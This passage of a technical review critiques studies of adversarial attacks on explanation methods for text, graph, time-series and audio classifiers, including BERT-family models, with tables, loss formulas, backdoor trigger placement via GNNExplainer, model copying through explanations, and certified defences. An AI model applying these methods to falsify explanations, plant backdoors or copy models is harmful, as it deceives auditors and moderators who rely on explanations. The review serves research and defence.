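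| Model | Up to 10% of words changed: attack | Up to 10%: random choice | 40–50% of words changed: attack | 40–50%: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The paper's abstract reports that the correlation drops by over 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change. In this table, randomly chosen replacements alone lower the correlation by 19% to 27%, and the attack lowers it by another 15 to 20 percentage points.

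Adversarial training protected heatmaps well in the image experiments, but here the adversarially trained model had the least stable explanations. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary BERT, so the cause could be BERT itself rather than the training.

The LIME results are harder to use because the paper gives identical numbers for the rank correlation and for the overlap between the most important words. One of the two tables was almost certainly copied by mistake.

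The model's confidence can also fall sharply while the predicted label stays the same. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" was changed to "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model still classified the review as negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

Replacing a word with a synonym can also justify a different explanation. "Decent" is weaker praise than "good", so it should probably get a lower score when an attacker substitutes it. A different explanation is evidence of a fault only if the basis for the model's prediction stayed the same, and none of these measures checks that.

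### LIME's own noise

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this variation in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* before testing any attacks. They varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% to 84% on two datasets of short texts and 71.5% on longer film reviews. They criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples, which makes LIME look more fragile than it is in normal use.

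They also object to attacks that replace the most important words, because this naturally changes the explanation. Their own attack, XAIFooler, replaces only less important words. It changes up to a tenth of the text, or up to three words in short texts, and keeps the replacements that most disturb LIME's ranking.

The next table shows how many of the top-ranked words stayed at the top, averaged over DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. The first results column is for unchanged text, so it measures only LIME's noise.

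| Dataset | Average length | Top words counted | Unchanged text | Random synonyms | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 words | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 words | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Tweets | 11 words | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

On the film reviews, 27% of the top words dropped out after the attack, but 17% dropped out even with the text unchanged. Such noise would account for roughly 60% of the loss on the two datasets with longer texts and 40% on the tweets. Noise alone produced a smaller share of the change in how many places the top words moved, about half on film reviews and a quarter on tweets.

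XAIFooler has an effect beyond the noise, but on tweets it left only slightly fewer top words in place than random synonyms did. This is unsurprising, since three swaps can replace more than a quarter of an 11-word tweet.

Burger and colleagues also attacked a hate speech classifier, whose explanations a moderator might rely on. In one tweet, changing "think" to "thinking" moved "thinking" from fifth to first in LIME's ranking and "liberals" from first to second. The tweet already contained "thinking", and LIME treats all copies of a word as one feature, so the change gave that feature a second copy. It also made the sentence ungrammatical.

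### How different is different enough?

Attacks on explanations have no natural criterion for success, unlike attacks on predictions, which succeed when the label changes. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) set similarity thresholds and looked for the fewest word swaps needed to reach them. They compared XAIFooler's search with a genetic algorithm on about 20 texts from each of two datasets.

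The success rate depended heavily on the similarity measure. On the symptom descriptions, the genetic algorithm had to bring similarity down to 30%. It always succeeded under Kendall's measure, which counts pairs of words that have changed order. It succeeded 5% of the time under the Jaccard index, which measures the share of words the lists have in common, and never when the index was weighted by importance.

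Rank-biased overlap, the measure that guides XAIFooler, shows how much can depend on one setting:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A_d,

where A_d is the share of words that the top d places of both lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth d. With p = 0.5, first place counts for half of the total. If the top two words trade places and nothing else changes, A₁ falls from 1 to 0 and every other term stays the same, so the similarity drops from 100% to 50%. A user might not care which of the two words came first, but the attack would count as a success at the 50% threshold. This probably explains why success rates under this setting were the same at thresholds of 50% and 60%.

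One swap was often enough. Changing "really" to "truly" in a patient's account lowered this measure to 49.1% without changing the meaning. But the older search changed "knees" to "hips" in a description of a rash, which passed the automatic checks even though it gives a doctor false information. It also changed "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". Such replacements make the text results weaker evidence of a practical threat, a problem the attacks on heatmaps don't have. An attacker would have to check the wording by hand or use a better tool for choosing replacements.

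### Changing the classifier

An attacker who controls the classifier can change the explanation without changing the text. Ali and colleagues' attack, *Tamp-X* (2022), alters a text classifier's activations, the values its units pass to one another. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022), the attacker first masks random keywords to see how they affect the classifier, then tampers with its activation functions.

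The original and altered classifiers almost always made the same decisions, but their explanations differed significantly. The attack affected both gradient-based and perturbation-based explanation methods, so comparing the results from a method of each type might not expose it.

The altered classifiers were also harder to fool with ordinary evasion attacks, possibly because the tampering hides the signals that both explanation methods and attackers use to find important words. A seller could advertise the tampered model as more secure, and a standard robustness test would support the claim.

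*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), which Sinha and colleagues cite, instead adds a second model to the original to change its gradients. Pachl and colleagues don't include the paper in their table.

### Using word importance to change the label

Most of the attacks above are modeled on TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which aims to change the prediction rather than the explanation. It deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much the classifier's score changes, and replaces the important ones with synonyms until the label changes. Human reviewers found the altered texts grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. The attacks on explanations use the same method for choosing synonyms, but their evaluations mainly use automatic measures of text quality.

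Deleting a word and measuring how the classifier's score changes is a simple perturbation-based explanation. TextFooler ranks words this way, so it works much like an "XAI-enhanced" attack, although the paper never calls the ranking an explanation and the table doesn't list it. Which text attacks appear in the column for misleading a classifier therefore depends partly on what researchers called their methods.

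The table lists *TextTricker* (Xu and Du, 2020), which uses white-box access to choose words by their effect on the model's loss or by gradients calculated on the word embeddings. The table's other entry, a paper by Chai and colleagues, is in the row for perturbation-based methods. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) used explanations to choose which words to replace with synonyms in attacks on sentiment classifiers.

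An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can rank words by importance, as TextFooler does, with one query per word. An explanation from the service would save those queries, but withholding it wouldn't stop the attack. An explanation would help the attacker more if the service returned only labels, because deleting a single word often leaves the label unchanged, and the attacker then learns nothing about that word's importance.

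### Explanations written by language models

All of these attacks target classifiers that choose from a short list of labels (at most 21 in the studies by Ivankay, Sinha and Burger). A large language model can instead write a long answer and then explain it in prose.

Attributions for such a model still fit the table's rows. A developer can calculate gradients for the next word, or delete parts of the prompt and see how the word's probability changes. But a long answer contains hundreds of words, so the developer first has to decide which part to explain. An attacker who controls the report could mislead readers through the choice of which part to explain, without falsifying any scores.

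Explanations that a language model writes for its own decisions don't fit any of the rows. Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes, "Your debt is too high." Unlike a gradient or the result of a perturbation test, this sentence has no formula connecting it to the calculation that produced the refusal. An auditor can check a gradient by recomputing it, but can test the sentence only indirectly, for example by lowering the debt in the application and asking the model again.

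Explanations that a language model writes for its own answers need their own row in the table. The closest existing row is for interpretable models, which Pachl and colleagues describe as models that produce explanations together with their predictions, including attention-based networks. (By that definition, Ivankay and colleagues' attack on attention weights also belongs in this row, but the table lists it only under backpropagation-based methods.) Self-written explanations don't fit there because a language model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer, whereas a decision tree's rules are the calculation that produces its prediction.

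The columns for attacks on explanations fit better. An attacker can still change the input, by editing the prompt or a document the model reads, or change the model by training it further. The main difference is that the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so the attacker can't replace the explanation method separately, and training the model to give false reasons might also change its answers.

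Measuring success would be harder than with word scores. Two explanations can give the same reason in different words, or opposite reasons in almost the same words. Language models' output is also usually partly random, so a study would need to measure how much the explanation varies with the same prompt, a baseline like the one Burger and colleagues used for LIME.

*Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* (2023) describes a similar attack. The target model recognises the activity in a picture and explains its prediction in a sentence, and the attack changes that sentence. The table's rows are organised by input type, so the attack would belong under images, but none of the image rows covers an explanation in words.

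## Graphs: changing edges to change the explanation

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as atoms and bonds or people and friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly combines it with the lists of the node's neighbours. After two rounds, a node's list reflects all nodes within two edges of it. The GNN can then classify individual nodes, such as accounts on a social network, or combine all the lists to classify a whole graph, such as a molecule.

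An explanation is usually a small subgraph of the edges that supposedly account for the prediction. An attacker can only add or remove edges, not change them slightly as with pixels, and a budget limits the number of changes.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, describe how this could harm bystanders. A GNN flags a social media account as malicious, and the explanation shows its links to other malicious accounts. If an attacker adds links from the account to carefully chosen ordinary users, the GNN may still flag the account, but the explanation may now highlight those users, and moderators could flag them as malicious too.

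### Attacking the way an explanation method learns

The attacks target GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, three perturbation-based methods. They give each edge a score between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the edge counts, then adjust the scores, M, to minimise the explanation loss

L(M) = prediction loss with the edges weighted by M + C(M).

The first term is small if the model still makes its original prediction on the weighted graph. In GNNExplainer, C(M) includes a penalty for high scores, which keeps the explanation small. The edges with the highest final scores form the explanation.

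The attacker tries to push as many of these explanatory edges as possible out of the explanation, but may not delete them, because that would be a trivial solution. The attacker must also stay within the budget, keep the prediction correct and pass a statistical test of whether the altered graph resembles the original. Finding the best changes is NP-hard, so Li, Pang and colleagues propose two approximate attacks.

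The loss-based attack fixes the scores of the explanatory edges at 0.7 and searches separately for other existing edges whose removal would strongly raise the explanation loss and for missing edges whose addition would do so. The attacker tries every way of splitting the budget between removals and additions and discards graphs that break the rules. The attacker then runs the explanation method on the remaining graphs and keeps the one whose explanation changed most.

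However, an edge can raise the loss without pushing anything out of the explanation. The deduction-based attack therefore simulates how the explanation method learns its scores. An edge's score rises during learning if a higher score lowers the loss. The attacker can't observe the intermediate scores, so they assume that all the explanatory edges start at 0 and rise together. The edges' final total is then roughly proportional to the average of

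L(0) − L(β),

where L(0) is the loss with the explanatory edges switched off, L(β) is the loss with all their scores at β, and β takes four values from 0.7 to 1. The attacker looks for changes that shrink this difference.

Suppose switching on the explanatory edges lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.2. If the attacker adds edges that carry the same signal, the loss without the explanatory edges might be only 0.3. Switching them on then lowers it by just 0.1, so they get low scores even though the prediction hasn't changed.

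The table shows the average share of explanatory edges that dropped out. OGBN-Products is a network of Amazon products that customers bought together, MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and Reddit-Binary contains discussion threads.

| Dataset and budget | Explanation method | Random changes | Loss-based attack | Deduction-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
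| OGBN-Products, 10 edges | GNNExplainer | 21.1% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| OGBN-Products, 10 edges | PGExplainer | 7.7% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| OGBN-Products, 10 edges | GSAT | 11.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| MUTAG, 2 edges | GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| MUTAG, 2 edges | PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| MUTAG, 2 edges | GSAT | 26.1% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Reddit-Binary, 2 edges | GNNExplainer | 33.3% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
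| Reddit-Binary, 2 edges | GSAT | 26.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% |

On MUTAG, two random changes had between 37% and 69% of the effect of the deduction-based attack. Much of the damage there therefore comes from fragile explanations rather than the sophistication of the attack. Simulating the learning process added less than 2 percentage points in every row but the last. Some of the change may be noise, since GNNExplainer can give quite different explanations for the same graph between runs.

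The altered graphs also changed 25% to 55% of the edges chosen by four other explanation methods that the attack didn't target.

Li, Pang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the formula for the explanation loss but not the explanation method's parameters. They consider this realistic for an online service that explains graphs uploaded by customers. But the loss includes the GNN's prediction, so minimising it by gradient descent normally requires the GNN or a good copy of it. When the attacker also had to guess the formula, the attack changed 49.0% of PGExplainer's edges on MUTAG. A simple baseline that deletes the highest-scoring edges outside the explanation changed 55.6%, but it requires access to those scores.

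### An attack with full access

GXAttack, from *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* by Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), gives the attacker full access to the GNN and to PGExplainer. The attacker maximises

Σ P(c | G) · ln P(c | G′) + β · (1 − cos(M, M′)),

where G′ is the altered graph and c runs over the classes. The first term is largest when the predicted probabilities stay the same. The second grows as the edge scores M′ become less similar to the original scores M, and here β sets the balance between the two. To use gradients, the attacker gives every possible edge a probability of being flipped (added if missing, removed if present), adjusts these probabilities, and finally draws a set of flips within the budget.

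The experiments used seven artificial datasets with 59 to 1,018 nodes, in which the true explanation is known. Accuracy is the number of edges that the explanation shares with the true one, divided by the number of edges in either. The attack could change up to 10 edges on the smallest dataset and 15 on the others, but it changed only 3.3 to 7.0 on average. Accuracy fell by 0.088 to 0.267, and at most 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. The predicted probabilities moved by 9 to 16 percentage points, which a user might notice.

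The transfer results cast doubt on how much of this fall comes from misleading the explanation method. The next table shows one run on the second dataset.

| Explanation method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% |
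| Edges picked at random | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

An attacker cannot fool a method that picks edges at random, but this method lost almost the same share of its accuracy as PGExplainer. On the other five datasets in this test, the random method lost 21% to 35%, and PGExplainer lost 30% to 37%. Much of the fall is probably due to the altered graph itself. Adding edges near a node brings more of the graph into its neighbourhood, and each explanation includes a quarter of the edges there, so it includes more wrong edges. GXAttack's objective also allows the attacker to delete edges of the true explanation.

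The parameter β controls how much the attacker tries to change the explanation, but raising it from 0.000001 to 10 made almost no difference to the attack, which supports the same conclusion. The experiments by Li, Pang and colleagues are better evidence of misleading explanations because their attacker can't delete the original explanatory edges.

In GEAttack, Fan and colleagues try to change both the prediction and the explanation. They had found that explanations can reveal edges added by an attacker, so an attacker who wants a wrong prediction also has a reason to control the explanation.

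### What counts as a small change

Graphs have no limit as simple as the one on pixel changes. One more friendship hardly changes an account with 500 friends, but a single edge can matter a great deal in a molecule. Removing the bond between the ring and the nitro group in nitrobenzene splits the molecule in two, and adding a fifth bond to a carbon atom gives a molecule that can't normally exist. Molecules in MUTAG have about 31 bonds on average, so a budget of two edges is about 6% of the bonds.

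The statistical test used by Li, Pang and colleagues compares how many neighbours the nodes have in the two graphs. It can't distinguish the compounds 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane. If the graph leaves out hydrogen, an attacker can turn one into the other by removing one edge and adding another, without changing how many nodes have each number of neighbours. The attack's rules don't require the result to be a possible molecule.

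As with synonyms, keeping the prediction the same doesn't solve the problem, because an altered molecule might cause mutations for a different reason.

Researchers haven't agreed on a measure. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) proposes measuring how much explanations overlap when edges change but the prediction doesn't. It also tries to avoid altered graphs that differ too much from the original data. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) compares graph embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole graphs. This may capture more than a count of edges, but if the embeddings come from a GNN, molecules that the GNN fails to distinguish will look similar even if a chemist could easily tell them apart.

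### Using explanations to place a backdoor

Explanations can also help an attacker choose where to put a backdoor trigger. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) poisoned 5% of the training graphs by adding a small, densely connected subgraph as the trigger and giving those graphs the attacker's chosen label. They used GNNExplainer to rank each graph's nodes by importance, then placed the trigger on the least important ones. This took 0.65 seconds per graph on a laptop processor.

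The table shows how often a trigger produced the chosen label. GIN and GraphSAGE are types of GNN, and the Facebook dataset contains graphs of user activity.

| Dataset and model | Random nodes | Most important nodes | Least important nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Facebook, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Molecules, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

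With GIN, choosing the least important nodes worked about as well as choosing nodes at random, and with GraphSAGE it worked slightly better. In a second experiment, the trigger changed features of individual nodes, and Xu and colleagues chose the features with GraphLIME, a version of LIME for graphs. Choosing features at random worked slightly better.

Xu and colleagues argue that the main benefit is stealth, because a defender is less likely to notice a change to an unimportant part of the graph. They didn't test this against a detector. The ranking also comes from the model before it was attacked. In the backdoored model the trigger decides the prediction, so an explanation would probably highlight the trigger wherever it was placed.

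### Copying a graph model

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, present EGSteal, which copies a GNN through a service that returns a prediction and an importance score for each node. The attacker trains the copy to match the predictions and to rank the nodes in the same order. If the service ranks node i above node j, the copy receives the penalty

−log σ(E′ᵢ − E′ⱼ),

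where E′ is the copy's own importance score and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the copy also scores i well above j. Ma and colleagues use rankings because different models and explanation methods produce scores on different scales.

The attacker also creates extra training graphs without more queries by removing unimportant nodes or changing the edges around them, then keeping the original label. This assumes that changes to unimportant parts never affect the prediction, which may be wrong for molecules.

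On NCI109, a dataset of molecules, EGSteal's copy agreed with the original on 86.0% of test graphs when the service used Graph-CAM, a graph version of CAM. A copy trained on predictions alone agreed on 74.4%, which is 11.59 percentage points lower. This comparison is close to the one Oksuz and colleagues propose, but only EGSteal's copy was trained on extra graphs. The extra graphs probably account for a small part of the gain, since an attack that added altered graphs without using explanations reached only 76.5%.

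The gain was 11.0 points with Grad-CAM explanations, compared with 4.1 with simple gradients, 3.6 with PGExplainer and 3.4 with GNNExplainer. Ma and colleagues suggest that Graph-CAM and Grad-CAM help most because the copy calculates its own scores with Graph-CAM. A provider could therefore reduce the gain by using a different method, though an attacker might be able to adapt the copy to that method.

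Architecture mattered too. Copies built as GINs generally gained the most, and graph transformers were harder to copy than other models.

EGSteal did less well on larger models that had been pre-trained on other data. On an HIV dataset its fidelity was 95.5%, below the 97.6% of a method that doesn't use explanations. That method's fidelity was identical in all five runs, which suggests that its copies gave every molecule the more common label. Fidelity is not very informative when one label is so common. EGSteal's copy was better at ranking active molecules above inactive ones, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.60.

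### Defences with guarantees

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced XGNNCert, the first defence that guarantees part of a graph explanation. It divides all possible edges into groups, for example 70, and builds one subgraph for each group. Each subgraph contains the graph's real edges from its own group, plus every possible edge, real or not, from 21 other groups. These extra edges don't depend on the graph, so changing one real edge affects only one subgraph.

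The GNN classifies every subgraph, and the majority decides the prediction. The explanation method then scores the edges in the subgraphs that agree with the majority. An edge gets a vote each time it scores highly in one of these subgraphs, and the real edges with the most votes form the explanation. Altering one subgraph can take a vote from one edge and give a vote to another, which narrows the gap between them by two. If a true edge leads its rivals by 13 votes, altering six subgraphs can narrow that lead by at most 12, so the edge stays in the explanation.

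On one artificial dataset, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five true edges would stay in the explanation as long as the attacker changed no more than a set number of edges, which averaged 6.2. An attacker could still falsify the other three. XGNNCert did much better than its guarantee when tested against the 2024 attack. With two edges changed, at most 7.4% of the explanation changed on any of five datasets, compared with 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

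The defence makes explanations less accurate when there is no attack. On two datasets of real molecules, PGExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.468 and from 0.531 to 0.373. The defence also requires running the explanation method up to 70 times, and the result can depend on how the nodes are numbered.

*ATEX-CF* (February 2026) still cited XGNNCert as the first guarantee for classifying whole graphs. Counterfactual explanations of graphs remain fragile. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested several methods by randomly changing 4% of the edges and slightly altering 4% of the nodes, which typically amounted to just one edge or node. None stayed acceptably robust across the datasets.

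XGNNCert doesn't protect against an attacker who retrains the model, and it isn't meant to stop an attacker from copying the model. EGSteal could probably use XGNNCert's stable explanations too. Ma and colleagues left defences against EGSteal to future work.

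## Time series and audio: choosing both the prediction and the explanation

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the readings from several motion sensors. Each sensor is a channel. An explanation usually gives every channel a score at every time step, and software draws the scores as a coloured band over the curve.

People who read signals often look for short events. Cardiologists, for example, diagnose a bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction) mainly from the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. They would probably believe an explanation that highlights one unbroken stretch around the spike and distrust one that highlights scattered points. An attacker therefore has to control the explanation's shape as well as its position.

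An explanation can look neat and still be wrong, even without an attack. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance* reports that these methods fail systematically when the class depends on a dominant frequency or a trend. Researchers commonly assume that classes in EEG recordings of brain activity depend on such features.

Explanations of signals can also be unstable. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) places the same data at different positions in a longer window filled with random noise, then compares the explanations. On an ECG dataset, the rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.95 with a recurrent network but 0.32 with a transformer.

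### The attacker's objective

TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler) is a dual attack from *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The attacker looks for the altered signal x′ that minimises

d(g(f, x′), m), subject to f predicting class t for x′ and no value changing by more than ε.

Here t is the class the attacker wants, m is the pattern the explanation should show, and d measures how far the explanation is from m. In practice, the attacker replaces the condition on the class with a weighted penalty. A larger weight changes more predictions but makes the explanation match m less closely.

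This is a white-box attack because the attacker needs gradients from both the classifier and the explanation method. It therefore doesn't work directly against LIME or other perturbation-based methods.

### Why an ordinary attack scatters the explanation

An ordinary evasion attack can move every value in the signal by ε, in whichever direction favours class t. Wang and colleagues prove that one such step pushes importance outside the target region. If the signal has n values and the region contains k of them, then on average

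total importance outside the region ≥ c · ε · (n − k),

where c doesn't depend on n.

The proof adds up many small changes in the outside scores. It assumes that at least a fixed share η of these scores respond to the step, each at an average rate of at least γ, so each responding score changes by about γε. The score's original value and the curvature of the explanation function can offset some of this change, but for a suitable range of ε each offsets at most a quarter of it. This leaves a change of at least γε/2 at each of these positions, which gives c = ηγ/2.

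Suppose the target region covers 40 steps of a 360-step heartbeat, and each step outside it gains 0.01 in importance. The added importance outside the region totals 3.2. In a signal ten times as long, with the same 40-step region, it would total 35.6, close to the 40 that the region would total if each of its scores were 1.

This growth requires γ and η to stay the same as signals get longer. That is impossible if the explanation method scales its scores to add up to 1, because the total outside the region cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues argue that their assumptions are plausible but don't measure γ or η.

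The theorem also covers only attacks that ignore the explanation. Nothing in its proof is specific to time, so it would apply equally to images, which usually have far more values. Yet the earlier joint attack on image classifiers controlled their heatmaps well. The theorem helps explain why ordinary attacks scatter explanations, but it doesn't show that a joint attack on signals needs a new design.

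### Choosing when and how to edit

In TSEF, the attacker first chooses which parts of the signal to edit. A time mask M gives every value in the signal a number between 0 and 1. The attacker adjusts these numbers to find the values whose removal would do most to produce class t and pattern m. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another discourages differences between neighbouring time steps, so the mask tends to select a few unbroken stretches.

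The attacker then chooses how to edit those stretches. A Fourier transform, F, splits them into frequencies, and the attacker multiplies each frequency by a number between 0 and 2, where 1 leaves it unchanged. If W contains these numbers, the altered signal is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + F⁻¹(W · F(M · x)).

Strengthening or weakening a slow wave changes a whole stretch of the signal smoothly, while changing values one by one can add jagged noise. But a small change to a few frequencies can produce a tall spike, so the attacker rescales the edit after every update to keep it within ε. The attack runs for about 100 rounds, each with 10 updates to the mask and 20 to the frequencies.

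### What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues used three artificial datasets and three real ones. In LowVar, the class depends on a stretch of unusually steady values. In SeqComb-UV (one channel) and SeqComb-MV (four channels), it depends on rising and falling stretches. The real datasets contain heartbeats (ECG), motion-sensor recordings of eight activities (PAM) and EEG recordings with and without seizures (Epilepsy). The main classifier was a transformer, and the explanation methods were integrated gradients, TIMEX and TIMEX++. The last two learn masks designed for time series.

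The table shows results for TIMEX++. PGD attacks only the prediction, and ADV² is the joint attack on image classifiers, adapted to signals. The percentage is the share of signals classified as the attacker intended. The second number measures how well the explanation matched the target region. A score of 1 means every value inside the region ranked above every value outside it.

| Dataset | Random changes | PGD | ADV² | TSEF |
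|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 1.4%, 0.786 | 84.6%, 0.258 | 79.5%, 0.617 | 84.8%, 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV | 2.7%, 0.471 | 50.2%, 0.465 | 46.8%, 0.533 | 56.8%, 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV | 9.0%, 0.452 | 74.5%, 0.484 | 73.5%, 0.630 | 78.9%, 0.661 |
| ECG | 9.3%, 0.636 | 94.6%, 0.639 | 93.5%, 0.705 | 95.1%, 0.713 |
| PAM | – | 59.7%, 0.696 | 58.5%, 0.820 | 61.4%, 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | – | 19.1%, 0.658 | 19.0%, 0.837 | 19.9%, 0.912 |

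TSEF's explanations matched the target best on every dataset, and TSEF did not change fewer predictions than the other attacks. The result was clearest on LowVar, where PGD scattered the explanation while TSEF kept it in place. On ECG and the two SeqComb datasets, however, explanations matched the target about as well after PGD as after random changes, so checking whether the explanation covered the right region would have given little warning of PGD either. On ECG, TSEF's match was also only 0.008 better than ADV²'s.

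The experiments behind these averages mostly test whether an attack can preserve the original explanation, although the objective allows any target. For the first four datasets, the target was the region that actually determined the original class. For PAM and Epilepsy, it was the top 10% of the original explanation. Moving the explanation to an unrelated part of the signal could be harder, so the averages don't show that an attacker can move it anywhere.

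The Epilepsy result is less alarming than its match of 0.912 suggests. The attacker tried to make seizures look like normal activity and failed about four times out of five. The paper reports the success rate and the match separately, so the high match may come mostly from signals whose prediction didn't change.

The changes may also be visible, because each value could move by up to 10% of the signal's range. For a heartbeat that spans 2 millivolts, this is 0.2 millivolts, or two small squares on standard ECG paper. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a cardiologist would notice.

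Both of TSEF's steps contributed to its results. On SeqComb-MV with TIMEX++, success fell from 78.9% to 49.1% without the time mask and to 67.8% without the frequency edit. The frequency edit mattered more on LowVar, where success fell from 84.8% to 75.4% without the mask and to 65.7% without the edit.

TSEF also gave a better match than ADV² on a convolutional network and on TimesFM 2.5, a model pre-trained on many time series. But on SeqComb-MV with TimesFM, TSEF's match was only 0.115 and ADV²'s was 0.100, so neither attack controlled the explanation.

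The attack carried over poorly to a separately trained classifier and explanation method. Signals made to fool a transformer with TIMEX++ still changed 67% of predictions on LowVar when the target used TIMEX, but their explanation match score was only 0.361, compared with 0.751 for a direct attack and 0.632 for random changes. An auditor with a second classifier and explanation method might notice the attack.

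### Was TSEF the first?

In 2023, Razmi, Lou and colleagues, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, attacked explanations of measurements collected over successive hospital visits. Wang and colleagues' later description of their work as "the first assessment of adversarial robustness in time series explainers" is therefore too broad. Their paper doesn't cite the 2023 paper, although Li Xiong is an author of both.

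Razmi and colleagues attacked RETAIN, a recurrent network that uses attention weights to score each measurement at each visit. Their attack keeps the prediction the same but makes the explanation resemble a target, such as another patient's explanation, so the false explanation looks medically realistic. They limited the sum of the changes to the input rather than the largest change, because health records contain many zeros and filled-in values.

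RETAIN's prediction and explanation depend on the same weights, so changing one can change the other. Whenever the predicted class changes, the attacker halves the weight on the explanation goal and doubles the weight on keeping the class. This can leave the record close to the decision boundary, where a detector might notice it, so two other versions of the attack also keep the model's confidence high or close to its original level.

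A detector built for ordinary attacks on health records failed to catch the attack. Cleaning the records with an autoencoder, a network trained here to remove noise, protected the explanations better than SmoothGrad did.

Wang and colleagues define an explanation method as any function that scores each feature at each time step. RETAIN fits this definition, even though it produces its own explanations instead of using a separate method. Wang and colleagues have a better case for being first to control both the class and the explanation of a time series classifier, since Razmi and colleagues kept the class unchanged.

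### The paper in the table's audio row

Audio classifiers often work on a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Explanations of their predictions can therefore look like image heatmaps.

The table's one paper on audio, *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022), uses attacks on classifiers to test explanations. Explanations are hard to check because nobody knows what a model's predictions are actually based on. But if a small change to the input flips the prediction, that change caused the flip, and a good explanation should highlight it.

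For audio, Hoedt and colleagues altered recordings to change the predictions of a network that detects singing in music. They divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles and used LIME to pick the three that best explained the new prediction. They then added only the parts of the change inside those rectangles to the original recording, which flipped 32% of predictions from "sing" to "no sing" and 41% in the other direction. Choosing the rectangles with the largest changes flipped more predictions than using LIME for almost any number of rectangles. With LIME, it took nearly all 20 rectangles to flip close to 100% of the predictions.

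In a second test, they changed only one, three or five rectangles and kept the recordings whose prediction still flipped. Even when they changed only one rectangle, LIME found it less than half the time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which measures the effect of hiding everything in a rectangle, including the original music. A rectangle full of singing can strongly affect the classifier's output even if the attacker barely changed it. The test shows that LIME is poor at finding the attacker's changes, but not that its explanations are otherwise wrong.

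Hoedt and colleagues also tested LIME and 12 gradient-based explanations on five image networks. They divided each image into about 11 irregular segments and added back the changes in the three that each explanation ranked highest. With LIME's segments, this flipped 38% to 69% of predictions, depending on the network, and LIME did better than the standard gradient methods on all five. Three segments are a larger share of an image than three rectangles are of a spectrogram, so these rates don't show that LIME works better on images. But on images LIME did at least as well as choosing the largest changes, which it failed to do on audio.

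Pachl and colleagues probably included Hoedt and colleagues' paper because it combines altered inputs with explanations. They list it twice among the attacks on explanations, but neither entry fits, because Hoedt and colleagues didn't try to falsify explanations and used gradient-based methods only on images. The table therefore contains no real attack on an explanation of audio.

### A newer attack on audio heatmaps

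In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) tried to falsify explanations for classifiers that detect AI-generated songs. Their attack changes Grad-CAM and LRP heatmaps, with a penalty for changing the prediction. It also exploits masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one at a similar frequency, by penalizing added sound only above the level that the music should hide.

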